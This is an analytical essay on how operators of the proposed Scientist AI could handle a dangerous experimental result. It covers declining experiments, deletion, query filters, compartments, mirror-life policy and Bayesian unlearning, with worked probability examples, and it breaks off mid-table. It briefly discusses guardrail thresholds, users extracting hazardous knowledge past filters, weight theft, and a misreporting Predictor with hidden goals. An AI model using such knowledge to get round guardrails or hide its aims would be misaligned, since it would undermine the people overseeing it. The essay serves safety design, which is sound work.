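# What to Do with a Dangerous Result in a Scientist AI's World Model

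## How a dangerous result enters a scientist AI's world model

A scientist AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. It would weigh many competing theories at once and adjust the weights as experimental results came in. Most results would be harmless, and many would be useful. A few might be dangerous for anyone to know, because they would show that some cheap way of doing great harm works. The people in charge of such a system have five options: decline to run the experiment, delete the result afterwards, keep it but restrict the questions that users may ask, store it in a part of the model that they can lock or remove, or use it like any other result. How well each option can work depends on where the result ends up in the system, which is in more places than one might expect.

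*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed the scientist AI design as an alternative to AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on their own to reach goals. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the work, is scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) set out a mathematical version of the design, with definitions and a safety theorem.

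The Scientist AI is a research proposal, so any account of what it does with a result describes a design, as set out in 2025 and 2026. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues give only a set of requirements, with no finished algorithm, for one essential stage, converting raw sources into usable data, and they leave empirical validation of that stage to future work. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the nonprofit LawZero's plain-language announcement of the paper, calls the work a foundation and proposes experiments to test its assumptions.

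### Theories, data and the Predictor

Before taking any data into account, the system assigns a prior probability to every theory it can express. A theory is a causal model, meaning a program that specifies, for each fact about the world, which other facts cause it and how much is left to chance. Every theory starts above zero, but long ones start very low. In the 2025 version, the prior probability falls exponentially with a theory's length, so ten extra bits of description make it 1,024 times lower.

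Then come the data, a dataset D_n of n observations, each one a statement in ordinary language, mathematics or code. Conditioning the prior P_0 on the dataset gives the posterior:

P_n(·) = P_0(· | D_n)

A theory's posterior weight is proportional to its prior multiplied by its likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under that theory. Theories that make the data probable gain weight, and the others lose it. The world model is the whole weighted set of theories. The AI answers a question by averaging the theories' answers by posterior weight, instead of relying on a single favoured theory.

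No computer can calculate that average exactly over every possible program, so engineers would train a neural network, the Predictor (called the "inference machine" in 2025), to approximate it. The Predictor takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the posterior probability P_n(y | x). It keeps no memory between queries, so it can use only what it learned in training and what the query contains.

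A companion model called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements that bear on a query. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements, and averaging over several sets of them can improve the final answer. The system can also show the statements to the user as an explanation trace. The scaffold, which is ordinary auditable code, calls the Predictor and controls what the system releases. As a guardrail, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how much harm an answer would do and withholds the answer if the estimate exceeds a set threshold.

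### The research cycle

Bengio and colleagues describe scientific work with the 2025 design as a loop. The system holds a distribution over theories that explain the data so far. A trained generator proposes experiments, favouring those likely to tell the theories apart. Humans perform or simulate the experiments, the new observations go into the dataset, and the loop repeats.

The way the 2026 version labels data matters for dangerous results. Every record must enter the dataset as either a factual observation or a communication act. Factual observations are direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements. A communication act records that a named source made a claim at a certain time and place, and leaves open whether the claim is true. For example, an instrument reading would be a factual observation, while a journal article reporting the same reading would be a communication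 act.

Bengio and colleagues also hold the dataset fixed throughout a training run. If people later observe the consequences of the system's answers, those observations may enter only a larger dataset, D_n′ ⊇ D_n, for a subsequent run. The rule is meant to keep training from favouring Predictors whose answers push the world in some direction, but it also seems to cover the outcome of an experiment that the system suggested. Between the measurement and the next training run, the laboratory staff have therefore seen the outcome and a record of it exists, but the current Predictor is unchanged.

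### What makes a result dangerous

An information hazard is a risk that true information will reach someone who causes harm with it, deliberately or by accident. The hazard comes from what the information lets people do, so even information that was obtained legitimately and handled well can be hazardous.

A safe simulation can produce a result too dangerous to publish, while a test that endangers the people in the room may produce nothing that anyone could misuse. In the 2025 proposal, a guardrail screens the experiment generator for "dangerous or unethical experiments". Whether it would also catch a safe experiment with a dangerous result depends on whether its designers counted later misuse of the result as a harm.

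Information hazards also fall largely outside the problem that the safety theorem addresses. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, since such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. Their worry is a system with hidden goals that misreports. But an honest system can still tell a user whether a weapon would work, and greater accuracy makes its answer more dangerous. The 2026 paper explicitly puts human misuse of an honest Predictor out of scope, and LawZero repeats the exclusion in its announcement. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues did give the design of bioweapons as an example of misuse and called for guardrails, security measures and law, adding that technical solutions alone would not be enough.

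A *result* is the record of an experiment's outcome in the dataset, and a *finding* is what the result shows about the world. An administrator can quickly delete a result, but the mechanism it revealed still works, and other records may point to it.

### A worked example

Let M be the hypothesis that a certain mechanism works. Suppose that, given the dataset so far, the system assigns M a probability of 0.10, which serves as the prior for the next result. A laboratory then runs a test that comes out positive 90 per cent of the time if M is true and 5 per cent if M is false. The result, R1, is positive.

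The overall probability of a positive result was

P(R1) = 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.09 + 0.045 = 0.135

and the share of it that comes from M being true is

P(M | R1) = 0.09 / 0.135 ≈ 0.67

The same calculation is quicker with odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false, here 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. The prior odds on M were 1 to 9. Multiplying by 18 gives 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, which is again a probability of 0.67.

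The likelihood ratio of 18 is a property of the test, and 0.10 is the probability assigned to M before the test. Someone who had started with M at 0.01 would have ended at about 0.15 after the same positive result, and might reasonably have been unconcerned. So the danger of a result also depends on what else is in the dataset.

A negative result would have lowered the probability of M to about 0.012. Experiment generators are designed to select tests like this one, where either outcome changes the probability a lot. They usually rank tests by expected information gain, which is the average drop in uncertainty, measured in bits. The uncertainty about M is 0.47 bits before the test, and the test removes 0.27 bits on average. A generator that ranked tests by information gain alone would not avoid testing M.

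In the example, R1 enters as a direct measurement. A laboratory's claim to have seen a positive result would be weaker evidence. Suppose the laboratory reports every positive run correctly but also reports one negative run in ten as positive. The two probabilities then become 0.91 and 0.145, and the likelihood ratio falls from 18 to about 6.3. The probability of M rises only to 0.41, which is still about four times its starting value.

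### Where the finding sits afterwards

After the next training run, the finding that M probably works sits in at least five places.

The most obvious route is the dataset record. There may well be several records, since a laboratory that gets R1 also writes a notebook entry, some messages and perhaps a draft paper, and each of these could enter the dataset as a communication act. Under the 2026 design, when a query involves a record in which somebody merely asserts that M works, the Explainer must include "M works" itself among the statements it considers, and the Predictor must then assign that statement a probability.

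The posterior probability of M is now 0.67. The posterior is a mathematical function of the prior and the dataset. Unlike the record, it isn't stored anywhere, so the only way to edit it is to change the prior or the dataset. Bengio and colleagues require predictions about the future to reuse the causal mechanisms that explain past data, so a rise in M's probability also changes the probability of every event in which the mechanism plays a part.

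The Predictor is what physically exists, and the finding is in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. If training went well, a query about M returns a number close to 0.67, though no single weight holds that figure. Training would also have adjusted the answers to paraphrases of the question, to its consequences and to neighbouring topics, because the objective penalises any disagreement with the posterior on these too.

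The finding also spreads through the system's by-products. Users' files may contain explanation traces that mention M. In the 2025 design, the world model generates synthetic data to train the inference machine, and after R1, M would work in about two thirds of the simulated worlds where it comes up. Bengio and colleagues also suggest distilling the general system into narrow ones for particular sciences, and a narrow system for the relevant field would retain what the general system had learned about M.

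The result also has an easily missed effect on the choice of later experiments. The system is less certain about M at 0.67 than it was at 0.10, with 0.92 bits of uncertainty compared with 0.47. If the test's errors are independent between runs, a second run would now be expected to yield about 0.55 bits, twice as much as the first. Without intervention, an information-seeking generator would therefore propose more work on M, and an attentive reader could infer from its proposals that the system had found something there.

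The people who ran the test also know the finding, as does anyone they told. They may have known it before it entered the system's world model.

The five options act on these places very unevenly:

| Option | What it acts on | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Not running the experiment | All five places, by keeping the finding from arriving | M at 0.10, and the earlier data behind that figure |
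| Deleting the result | The dataset record, and through it the posterior that the next training run aims at | The weights of a Predictor already trained on the result, existing by-products, people's memories |
| Restricting queries | None of the five; it acts on the scaffold, which controls what comes out | The finding in all five places |
| Storing the result in a separable part of the model | The weights, by confining the finding to some of them, and any by-products made while that part is locked | The dataset record, people's memories |
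| Keeping the result in full use | None of the five | The finding in all five places, including the Predictor on which the guardrail itself relies |

Deleting a record from the dataset does not change weights that have already been trained on it. If the operators erase R1 the day after a training run, the Predictor still outputs 0.67. To bring the output back to 0.10, they would have to retrain without the record or alter the weights directly, and they would also have to find the notebook entry and the draft paper. If they act before the Predictor is trained on R1, they have to deal only with the records and the people who know the result. Of the five options, only deciding not to run the experiment keeps people from learning the result.

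## Not running the experiment

If a laboratory never runs the test of M, there is no result to leak, no technician has to keep one secret, and nobody has to rely on a deletion, a query filter or a lock. Those safeguards have to keep working for as long as the mechanism stays dangerous, which may be decades. A safeguard with a 2 per cent chance of failing each year has about a 45 per cent chance of failing at least once in thirty years.

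That is essentially the whole case for declining, and it's a good one. But it assumes that somebody can recognise the test as dangerous before running it, that the model doesn't already contain the answer, and that another laboratory isn't about to produce it.

### How the design would screen experiments

In the 2025 design, Bengio and colleagues would train the experiment generator to sample experiments with a probability that rises with the information each is expected to yield, rather than always pick the most informative one. Calculating the expected information takes a lot of computation, so a second network estimates it. To create training cases for this network, the system draws a candidate experiment, draws a theory from the posterior, and then draws the outcome the experiment would have if that theory were correct.

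The guardrail blocks a proposed experiment if the probability that it violates at least one plausible reading of a safety rule exceeds a threshold. Bengio and colleagues want a stricter threshold when the probability estimate is unreliable. The "at least one" condition matters for information hazards because a rule as vague as "cause no harm" can plausibly cover teaching people something dangerous. The guardrail might therefore stop a physically safe experiment even if nobody had written a rule about misuse of the result.

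The decision to run the test has to come before anyone knows the outcome, though. With M at 0.10, the chance of a positive result is 13.5 per cent. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a positive result would lead to serious misuse one time in ten. The risk of serious misuse from running the test is then about 1.4 per cent, so a threshold of 1 per cent would block the test and a threshold of 5 per cent would allow it. A threshold on probability alone is also the same for a small accident and an epidemic, so engineers would have to set it much lower where the possible harm is larger.

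For each proposal, the guardrail could use the estimator's invented outcomes to assess what people could do with a given outcome if it occurred. This would work for mechanisms to which the model assigns a meaningful probability. A mechanism with a probability near zero would rarely appear among the sampled theories, so the guardrail would miss it.

Blocking a test also leaves M at 0.10. The test would still be as informative as before, so the generator will keep proposing it and its close variants, and the guardrail has to catch all of them. Engineers could retrain the generator to avoid the whole area, but they would lose the harmless experiments nearby.

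### What declining protects

How much a refusal protects depends on what the model already believes. For four starting points, the test of M works out as follows:

| M before the test | Chance of a positive result | M after a positive result | M after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.059 | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| 0.10 | 0.135 | 0.67 | 0.012 |
| 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| 0.95 | 0.858 | 0.997 | 0.67 |

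If M has a probability of 0.10, not running the experiment rules out a positive result that would raise it to 0.67. That increase of 0.57 is close to the largest this test could produce, which is 0.62 and occurs when M starts near 0.19.

If the probability that M works is already 0.95, the same positive result raises the odds from 19 to 1 to 342 to 1, but the probability rises only to 0.997. Anyone who could query the model could already learn that M very probably works. A negative result would now change the probability much more, lowering it to 0.67. Refusing to run the experiment rules out that result too, so when the model is nearly sure of a dangerous belief, declining to test it mostly prevents the belief from being corrected.

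These probabilities are the model's, and other people have their own. A reader who has no access to the model and gives M a probability of 0.10 would still raise it to 0.67 after seeing a published positive result. Declining to run the test would prevent that update even when the model's probability is 0.95, but so would running the test and not publishing the result.

Not running the test has a drawback in the 0.10 row as well. The test would come out negative 86.5 per cent of the time, and people could then worry about M a good deal less. A laboratory that declines to run it gives up this likely reassurance to avoid bad news that is less likely.

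### The call not to create mirror life

In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues asked that nobody create a mirror bacterium. Many of the molecules of life can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite form throughout.

The 38 signatories included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, two of them wrote in Think Global Health. Some signatories were giving up their own plans. The biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay had once hoped to help create mirror life, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* (2024).

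They make the same case for stopping early, but about a particular organism. They worry that a mirror bacterium would probably evade many immune defences in people, animals and plants, as well as many of the predators that keep bacteria in check. They considered the obvious safeguards and trusted none of them. Biologists could make the organism depend on a nutrient not found in nature, but it might evolve to live without it. Accidents happen even in high-security laboratories. Countermeasures exist in principle, but nobody could spread them across whole ecosystems.

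The signatories wanted no one to create mirror organisms, even with safeguards built in. They asked for rules against research with that goal, for funders not to support it, and for steps against making certain precursors, such as a complete mirror genome. They were open to changing this recommendation if compelling evidence showed that mirror life would be safe. They proposed no new restrictions on making mirror-image proteins and nucleic acids for research and medicine, and wanted much of the work on synthetic cells to continue.

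Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, drew a similar line by asking three questions they had devised earlier for experiments on dangerous pathogens. Does the work address a problem humanity needs to solve to protect itself from a serious threat? Have people with the right expertise weighed the benefits and risks? Can anyone reduce the risks? Mirror molecules largely pass and mirror organisms fail, partly because there may be safer ways to make the useful molecules. A guardrail could apply much the same questions to a proposed experiment, although no threshold can replace the expert review.

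Zhu (2025), whose laboratory builds mirror-image proteins, argued in *Nature* that dangerous organisms could be forbidden but that limits on basic research were premature. The laboratory had needed nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and a living cell is far more complicated. Zhu proposed waiting until someone assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from natural components. A mirror cell would be so much harder to make, Zhu argued, that there would still be time to write rules. Ratmir Derda, a chemical biologist, also considered the danger overstated. Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* reports Derda's point that some living things already use mirror-image sugars and that the human body has evolved to detect them.

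RAND, a US research institute, holds almost the opposite view on timing. According to *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Homeland Security News Wire's summary of RAND's July 2026 strategy, there are few reliable early warning signs, so adjusting the rules as the science develops gives little protection. Which view is right depends on how long after an ordinary synthetic cell a mirror one would follow, and nobody knows that. Zhu's checkpoint may be close. In *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* (The Straits Times, 2026), scientists at the National University of Singapore describe a synthetic cell from the University of Minnesota that copied its own genome, grew and divided for a few generations. They don't count it as alive, but it appeared within about a year of Zhu's article.

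Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the recommendations in September 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a worldwide moratorium. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) found that several US funders had ruled out paying for such work, but that no major scientific body had imposed a moratorium. According to The Straits Times, the United States barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms in July 2026. No binding global prohibition exists, and many of the restrictions don't apply to privately funded work. The signatories don't believe that anyone is actively trying to build a mirror bacterium now. So the call has changed what some institutions will fund, but nobody has yet had to give up an organism they could make.

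Mirror life is also an imperfect parallel for M, because its main danger is a living thing and M's is a fact. Mirror life does involve dangerous knowledge too, though. RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) warns that once one mirror organism existed, the knowledge needed to reproduce and modify it could spread quickly.

### Objections to declining

Some dangerous results come from experiments that look harmless, and the history of mirror life suggests that people can be slow to notice the danger. Ireland recounts that scientists warned of it in *Science* in 1992, yet the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 for work on designing and safely deploying mirror cells. Most of the 2024 signatories say they were sceptical of the danger at first. Screening is worth having even if it catches only the tests that people already recognise as dangerous, but operators will need another option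 ready for the results that get past it.

Suppose ten laboratories could run the same test and each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so in any given year. The chance that none of them runs it within five years is about 8 per cent. If one laboratory permanently refuses, that rises to about 10 per cent. One laboratory's refusal therefore does little to prevent the test, which is why RAND's strategy begins with collective restraint among the major scientific powers, especially China. Even a broad agreement could be ignored by bad actors, according to notes from a UK government roundtable quoted by MacKenzie, Black and Pal (2026) in *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*. Restraint is more likely to succeed when the research is slow and expensive. Adamala and colleagues thought mirror life was at least a decade away and would require large investments,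 but a quick test of M might face neither obstacle.

Refusing a test can also reveal information. If operators refuse one test in an otherwise open field, an observer has reason to raise their estimate of M, unless the operators also refuse plenty of harmless tests. Refusing by published category should reveal less, because the refusal then depends on the category rather than on any one mechanism. The mirror-life signatories were much more open, and released a 299-page technical report along with their call. RAND thinks secrecy about mirror life is infeasible anyway, and argues that openness builds trust. That makes sense when the idea is already public and the hard part is carrying it out. It's much less persuasive for M, because learning whether the mechanism works may be most of what a would-be attacker needs.

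The objection that not running the experiment would hold back defence is harder to answer. Zhu expects further work on mirror molecules to yield tools for detecting and breaking down mirror organisms. Adamala and colleagues reply that defensive research can go ahead without building the organism or its key precursors, for instance by studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules. MacKenzie and colleagues describe one such line of research, a method of recognising mirror life by the light that fluorescent markers give off, and suggest trying it on ordinary DNA and on a left-handed form that occurs naturally. Ireland reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, has drawn up other low-risk experiments on the open questions.

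Substitutes like these recover some of the lost knowledge, but the UK roundtable also concluded that many of the risks will stay poorly understood unless mirror life comes into being. Defenders who decline to test M have a similar problem. They can work on detecting or treating the harm it might do, but they must decide how much to spend on a threat to which the model assigns a probability of 0.10.

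### Running the test and sealing the outcome

As a middle course, the laboratory could run the test and put the result in restricted storage without anyone reading it. The instrument would write an encrypted record, and several people would have to agree to open it. If a threat involving M appeared later, they could have the answer in minutes. Before the next training run, the operators could decide whether to exclude the record or confine it to a compartment.

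The seal is then one more safeguard that has to hold for decades. Staff may see the result on the bench even if the instrument encrypts its data. The laboratory would also have to seal negative results, because if it published them, people could infer R1 from an unpublished outcome. So here too it gives up the reassurance that the experiment would probably have provided, at least until someone opens the record. Sealing the result also doesn't reduce any hazard that the experiment itself creates, such as a live mirror bacterium.

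That leaves sealing useful only for automated, physically harmless tests that take months to set up and whose answers defenders might one day need in a hurry. If a test is quick and cheap, the laboratory may as well decline to run it, since it can still do so when someone needs the answer.

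## Deleting the result and whether a Bayesian posterior can forget it

If a dangerous result gets past the screening of experiments, the operators can still delete it. Nobody can steal, leak or coax out a result that no longer exists, and no filter or lock can guarantee that. Bengio and colleagues mention malicious users who get dangerous knowledge out of AI systems despite safety training and guardrails, for purposes such as cyberattacks.

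Suppose a filter stops all but one in 100,000 attempts to get at M. A million attempts would then succeed about ten times, and a thief who copied the Predictor's weights could bypass the filter. Deletion only has to be done once, and a second team can check it.

Deletion also takes the result away from people who would have used it for protection, so it suits results that defenders are unlikely to need or that the laboratory could quickly get again. The case for deleting the second kind is weaker, because outsiders could probably get those results quickly too.

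All this assumes that deleting the result undoes what the system learned from it. The system learns by Bayesian updating, which in its textbook form has no step for removing evidence.

### Updating one step at a time

Under the textbook rule, called conditionalization, a reasoner who learns E sets the new probability of any hypothesis H to the old probability of H given E:

P_new(H) = P_old(H | E)

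Substituting E for H gives P_new(E) = P_old(E | E) = 1, so the evidence becomes certain and stays certain. If the reasoner later learns F, the probability of E becomes P_new(E and F) / P_new(F), which is again 1 because the numerator and denominator are equal when E is already certain. Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* surveys eight complaints that philosophers have raised about the rule, several of which are about this permanence.

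In the running example, R1 had a probability of 0.135 before the test and 1 afterwards, and no later evidence can lower it. M's probability can still fall, from 0.67 to 0.17 after one independent negative run and to 0.02 after a second. But if M is true, nine runs in ten come out positive and raise it. More testing will correct a mistaken belief in M, but the result is dangerous when the belief is true, and then testing will usually strengthen it.

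In *Unlearning and Seyab's theorem* (Porta Mana, 2018), two students argue about whether anyone can withdraw a certainty. One thinks the idea contradicts itself, because a person who could become unsure of a claim was never certain of it. On this view, people who seem to unlearn a claim were only almost certain of it, and then learned a further fact that cancelled their evidence, such as that somebody had mislabelled the samples.

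That is a fair description of how scientists come to disregard a faulty result, but it doesn't help with a result that is dangerous because it's correct. No true fact would cancel such a result, so the operators would have to make up a false one. Under the 2026 design, they could enter a fake retraction only as a communication act, and the Predictor would estimate how likely it was to be true. The original record would also remain in the dataset with the retraction.

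### Starting again from the prior

Porta Mana's other student replies that the rules of probability connect what to believe with A and what to believe without it, and that nothing in them fixes which of the two comes first in time. Since the 1950s, several philosophers have proposed an updating rule that works in both directions. A person's credences, or degrees of belief, should at any moment equal some original prior conditioned on the evidence that the person has at that moment:

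cr(·) = up(· | evidence held now)

Meacham calls the original prior an "ur-prior", and counts Timothy Williamson, Michael Titelbaum and Brian Hedden among those who have proposed rules of this form. If you give heads a probability of 0.5 and then see the coin land heads, you raise the probability to 1. If you later forget how it landed, conditionalization keeps you at 1 permanently, because you update from your previous credences, which already include the lost evidence. Under the ur-prior rule you return to 0.5, because the outcome is no longer part of your evidence.

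The philosopher Frank Arntzenius devised a stranger case. Two roads lead to Shangri-La, one through the mountains and one along the sea. The guardians toss a fair coin and send you by the mountains if it lands heads and by the sea if it lands tails. If you go by the mountains, you will forget nothing. If you go by the sea, the guardians will replace your memory of the trip with a false memory of the mountains as you enter Shangri-La. You know all of this before you set out.

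Suppose the coin lands heads. On the road you see mountains, so you are certain of heads. You arrive with your memories intact, and conditionalization would keep you certain. Yet it seems that you should now go back to 0.5, because you would remember mountains whichever road you had taken. The memory is equally probable on heads and on tails, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it doesn't change your initial credence of 0.5.

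Titelbaum (2007), in *Unlearning What You Have Learned*, took the example as proof that standard Bayesian models fail in stories about forgetting, and built a wider framework for them. Others defend the ordinary rule, conditionalization. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2004), in *Stopping to Reflect*, disputed the limitations Arntzenius claimed to have found, and the essay *Person moments make sense of anthropics* denies that any of his cases requires more than conditioning on evidence. Meacham reports two more defences. One is that conditionalization describes ideal reasoners, who never lose evidence. The other is that the urge to go back to 0.5 comes from thinking that only a person's present state matters, in which case no rule could link earlier beliefs to later ones.

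The dispute doesn't carry over to the scientist AI, because its designers have already chosen between the two rules. Their posterior, P_0(· | D_n), follows the ur-prior rule, with P_0 as the ur-prior and the dataset as the evidence now held. The previous posterior doesn't appear in the definition, so if the operators delete R1, the new target is P_0(· | D_n without R1), under which M has a probability of 0.10. Because the designers write P_0 down, they also avoid the philosophers' disagreement over whether a person's ur-prior is the person's first credences, the credences that someone with no evidence should have, or a set of standards for weighing evidence.

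They do have to start from it, though. Engineers might save computing time by continuing from the old Predictor's weights instead of training a new one. The new run would then begin with M at 0.67 and might stop before M had fully returned to its earlier value.

The guardians in Shangri-La replace the memory they erase with a false one, so people who came by the mountains can no longer trust their true memories. Forging records could cause the same problem. Suppose the operators replaced every positive result on M with a forged negative, and other records in the dataset described this practice. A negative record would then appear whatever the test had shown, so even a genuine negative would leave the probability of M at 0.10 instead of lowering it to about 0.012. The posterior depends on how records enter the dataset because Bengio and colleagues define conditioning on the dataset to include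 the fact that these particular statements were selected. Deleting a result without replacing it is better, although the gap can also be informative if the operators delete only positive results.

A policy of deletion would also strain two conditions in the 2026 paper. The first is that, as the dataset grows, it should come to contain all the information about the world's causal structure that observable facts can provide. If the operators permanently deleted every result on M, and no other data were relevant to it, the dataset would never distinguish between theories that differ only on M. The second is that nobody should curate the data adversarially. Bengio and colleagues are especially concerned about data chosen so that deploying the posterior has a particular effect, and deleting a result to prevent misuse also selects data this way, though with good intentions. The smaller posterior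 would still be well defined, but the paper's argument for accuracy wouldn't cover questions about M.

### Dividing a result back out

Recomputing the posterior from scratch is expensive, and there is a shortcut. Split the full dataset D into the data to erase, D_e, and the data to keep, D_r. For any theory T, Bayes' rule gives

P(T | D) = P(T | D_r) × P(D_e | T, D_r) / P(D_e | D_r)

and rearranging gives

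P(T | D_r) = P(T | D) × P(D_e | D_r) / P(D_e | T, D_r)

The term P(D_e | D_r) is the same for every theory, so one can leave it out and rescale the answers at the end until they add up to 1. Now assume that the erased and kept data are independent given the theory, meaning that somebody who knew T to be true could learn nothing about one set from the other. Then P(D_e | T, D_r) is simply P(D_e | T), which leaves the formula that Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2020), in *Variational Bayesian Unlearning*, start from:

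P(T | D_r) ∝ P(T | D) / P(D_e | T)

So one takes each theory's current probability, divides it by the probability that the theory gave to the erased data, and rescales. To remove R1 from the running example:

M: 0.667 / 0.90 = 0.741

not M: 0.333 / 0.05 = 6.667

P(M) = 0.741 / (0.741 + 6.667) = 0.10

In odds, dividing 2 to 1 by 18 gives 1 to 9 again. Porta Mana's "Seyab's theorem", which is Bayes's theorem run backwards, gives the same answer using the overall probability of a positive result: 0.135 × 0.667 / 0.90 = 0.10.

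Titelbaum's framework suggests a way to check the answer. Its central result, Generalized Conditionalization, is roughly that beliefs held at two times should agree once each set is updated on whatever evidence only the other had. Before the deletion, the system has R1 and gives M a probability of 0.67. After it, the system should still give M a probability of 0.67 on the supposition that the test came out positive. An auditor can check this with a suppositional query, which shows how strong the test is without revealing the result.

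The operators can destroy R1 before a full recomputation, which needs only the prior and all the remaining data. The shortcut, division, needs the current posterior and the likelihood of R1 under every theory, which they can't work out without knowing what R1 was. They would therefore have to keep the dangerous record until the division was done. But division still works if the remaining data are no longer available. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Bayesian Unlearning* (Rawat, Requeima and colleagues, 2022) studies that situation.

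Nguyen and colleagues note that the formula solves the problem directly when the unknowns are discrete. The scientist AI's theories are programs, which are discrete, so exact removal is possible in principle. But the engineers would have only the Predictor, with no list of theories and weights to divide, and the only sure way to give it the new target is to retrain it without R1. The formula is still useful for checking simple cases, since it shows that a properly retrained Predictor should return a number near 0.10.

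### When the division fails

Even with a full list of theories, the division can fail, most simply when a theory gave the erased result a probability of zero. Suppose that when M is false, the test of M comes out positive if and only if the test kit is contaminated. One kit in twenty is contaminated, which accounts for the 5 per cent. The combination of a false M and a clean kit then had a prior of 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. R1 was impossible under that combination, so updating on R1 reduced the combination's probability to zero, and the formula now gives zero divided by zero. If the operators leave it at zero and carry on with the other combinations, M comes out at 0.69, higher than before the removal. The operators can recover the missing 0.855 only from the prior.

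Rounding causes the same trouble in a milder form. For example, two rival theories might have priors of 0.70 and 0.30 and give a result probabilities of 0.9 and 0.00001, respectively. After the result, the second theory has a probability of about 0.0000048. If the computer stores six decimal places, it rounds this to 0.000005, and dividing the result out again restores the theory to 0.31, close to the correct 0.30. With only five decimal places, the stored value is zero and stays zero after the division. More convincing results therefore take more precision to remove.

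Approximate posteriors have a similar weakness. Nguyen and colleagues found that the standard approximation they studied is least reliable where the probability is small, and one of their remedies is to leave probabilities below a chosen threshold unchanged. This prevents large errors, but theories that the erased result had nearly eliminated remain nearly eliminated. If the result favoured M, those would mostly be theories on which M doesn't work, so the probability that M works would stay too high.

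An approximation can also make the division fail to produce a valid probability distribution. In an example from Rawat and colleagues, an unknown number θ has a prior proportional to exp(−θ⁴ + 1.5θ²), and two observations contribute likelihoods of exp(−(θ + 1)²) and exp(−(θ − 1)²). Multiplying all three gives a posterior proportional to exp(−θ⁴ − 0.5θ²). The Laplace approximation, a common shortcut, replaces this posterior with the bell curve that best fits its peak, exp(−0.5θ²), which drops the θ⁴ term. Dividing out either observation then leaves +0.5θ² in the exponent, so the function grows without limit and cannot be rescaled to add up to 1. The θ⁴ term in the exact posterior would have prevented this growth.

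The assumption of independence fails whenever two results share a source of error. Say the laboratory runs the test twice with the same kit and both runs come out positive. If M is false, the kit must be contaminated, so once the first run is positive the second is bound to be. If M is true, each run is positive 90 per cent of the time regardless of the kit. The probability of M after both runs is

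0.10 × 0.81 / (0.10 × 0.81 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.64

which is slightly lower than after one. The operators now want to remove the second run and keep the first. They should divide by its probability given the first run, which is 0.90 if M is true and 1 if M is false, and that takes M back to 0.67. If they use the test's usual error rate of 0.05 in place of the 1, they get 0.09, which is below the figure from before either run. And if they remove both runs as though these were independent, they get 0.006, when the correct answer is 0.10. Mistakes of this size would be easy to make, since repeated tests in one laboratory nearly always share something.

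Operators also have to divide by the same likelihood that the system used when it learned, which they can't do if nobody recorded the test's error rates. If they use a false-positive rate of 10 per cent from a later calibration, M comes out at 0.18. Recomputing the posterior or repairing a zero instead requires the original prior. The scientist AI's prior depends on the length of each theory, which depends on the language in which the theories are written, so engineers who changed the language between runs without keeping a copy of the old one would also have lost the old prior.

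Finally, an operator may divide out something that the system never learned. Rawat and colleagues show this with Bayesian linear regression, which fits a straight line to points and tracks the uncertainty. They trained a model on five points, and deleting all five correctly restored the prior. When they deleted a point that had never been in the data, they got a meaningless posterior, and they warn that more distant points can leave no valid posterior.

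If the line has only a slope to estimate and the noise variance is 1, each point adds the square of its x value to the precision of the slope estimate, which is the inverse of its variance. A model that starts at a precision of 1 and learns five points at x = 1 ends at 6. Deleting those points returns the precision to 1. Deleting a point at x = 3 that the model never learned gives 6 − 9 = −3, which corresponds to no distribution. Deleting one at x = 2 gives 6 − 4 = 2, which looks valid even though the model never learned that point either.

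The second kind of error is more worrying because nothing flags it. It could happen to M if two administrators each processed the same deletion request, so that R1 was divided out twice. The odds on M would fall from 2:1 to 1:9 after the first division and to 1:162 after the second, a probability of 0.006. The system would then treat a working mechanism as very unlikely to work. Retraining avoids this, because removing a record from a dataset twice has the same effect as removing it once.

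### Three operations called forgetting

So far, "forgetting" has meant removing evidence, but someone who asks a system to forget M might have either of two other operations in mind.

One kind of deletion is to give up a belief, which philosophers of belief revision call contraction. The operators leave R1 in place and directly lower the probability of M to a figure they choose. The other is to sum M out of the model, which statisticians call marginalisation. For every combination of values of the remaining variables, they add the probability with M true to the probability with M false, which leaves a model that no longer contains M.

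We can compare the three using the contaminated kit example. Suppose another event, B, is an outbreak of a particular harm, with a probability of 0.80 if M is true and 0.01 if M is false.

| State of the model | M works | The kit was contaminated | B happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before R1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.089 |
| After R1 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| After removing R1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.089 |
| After setting M to 0.10 by hand | 0.10 | 0.905 | 0.089 |
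| After summing M out | No answer | 0.37 | 0.54 |

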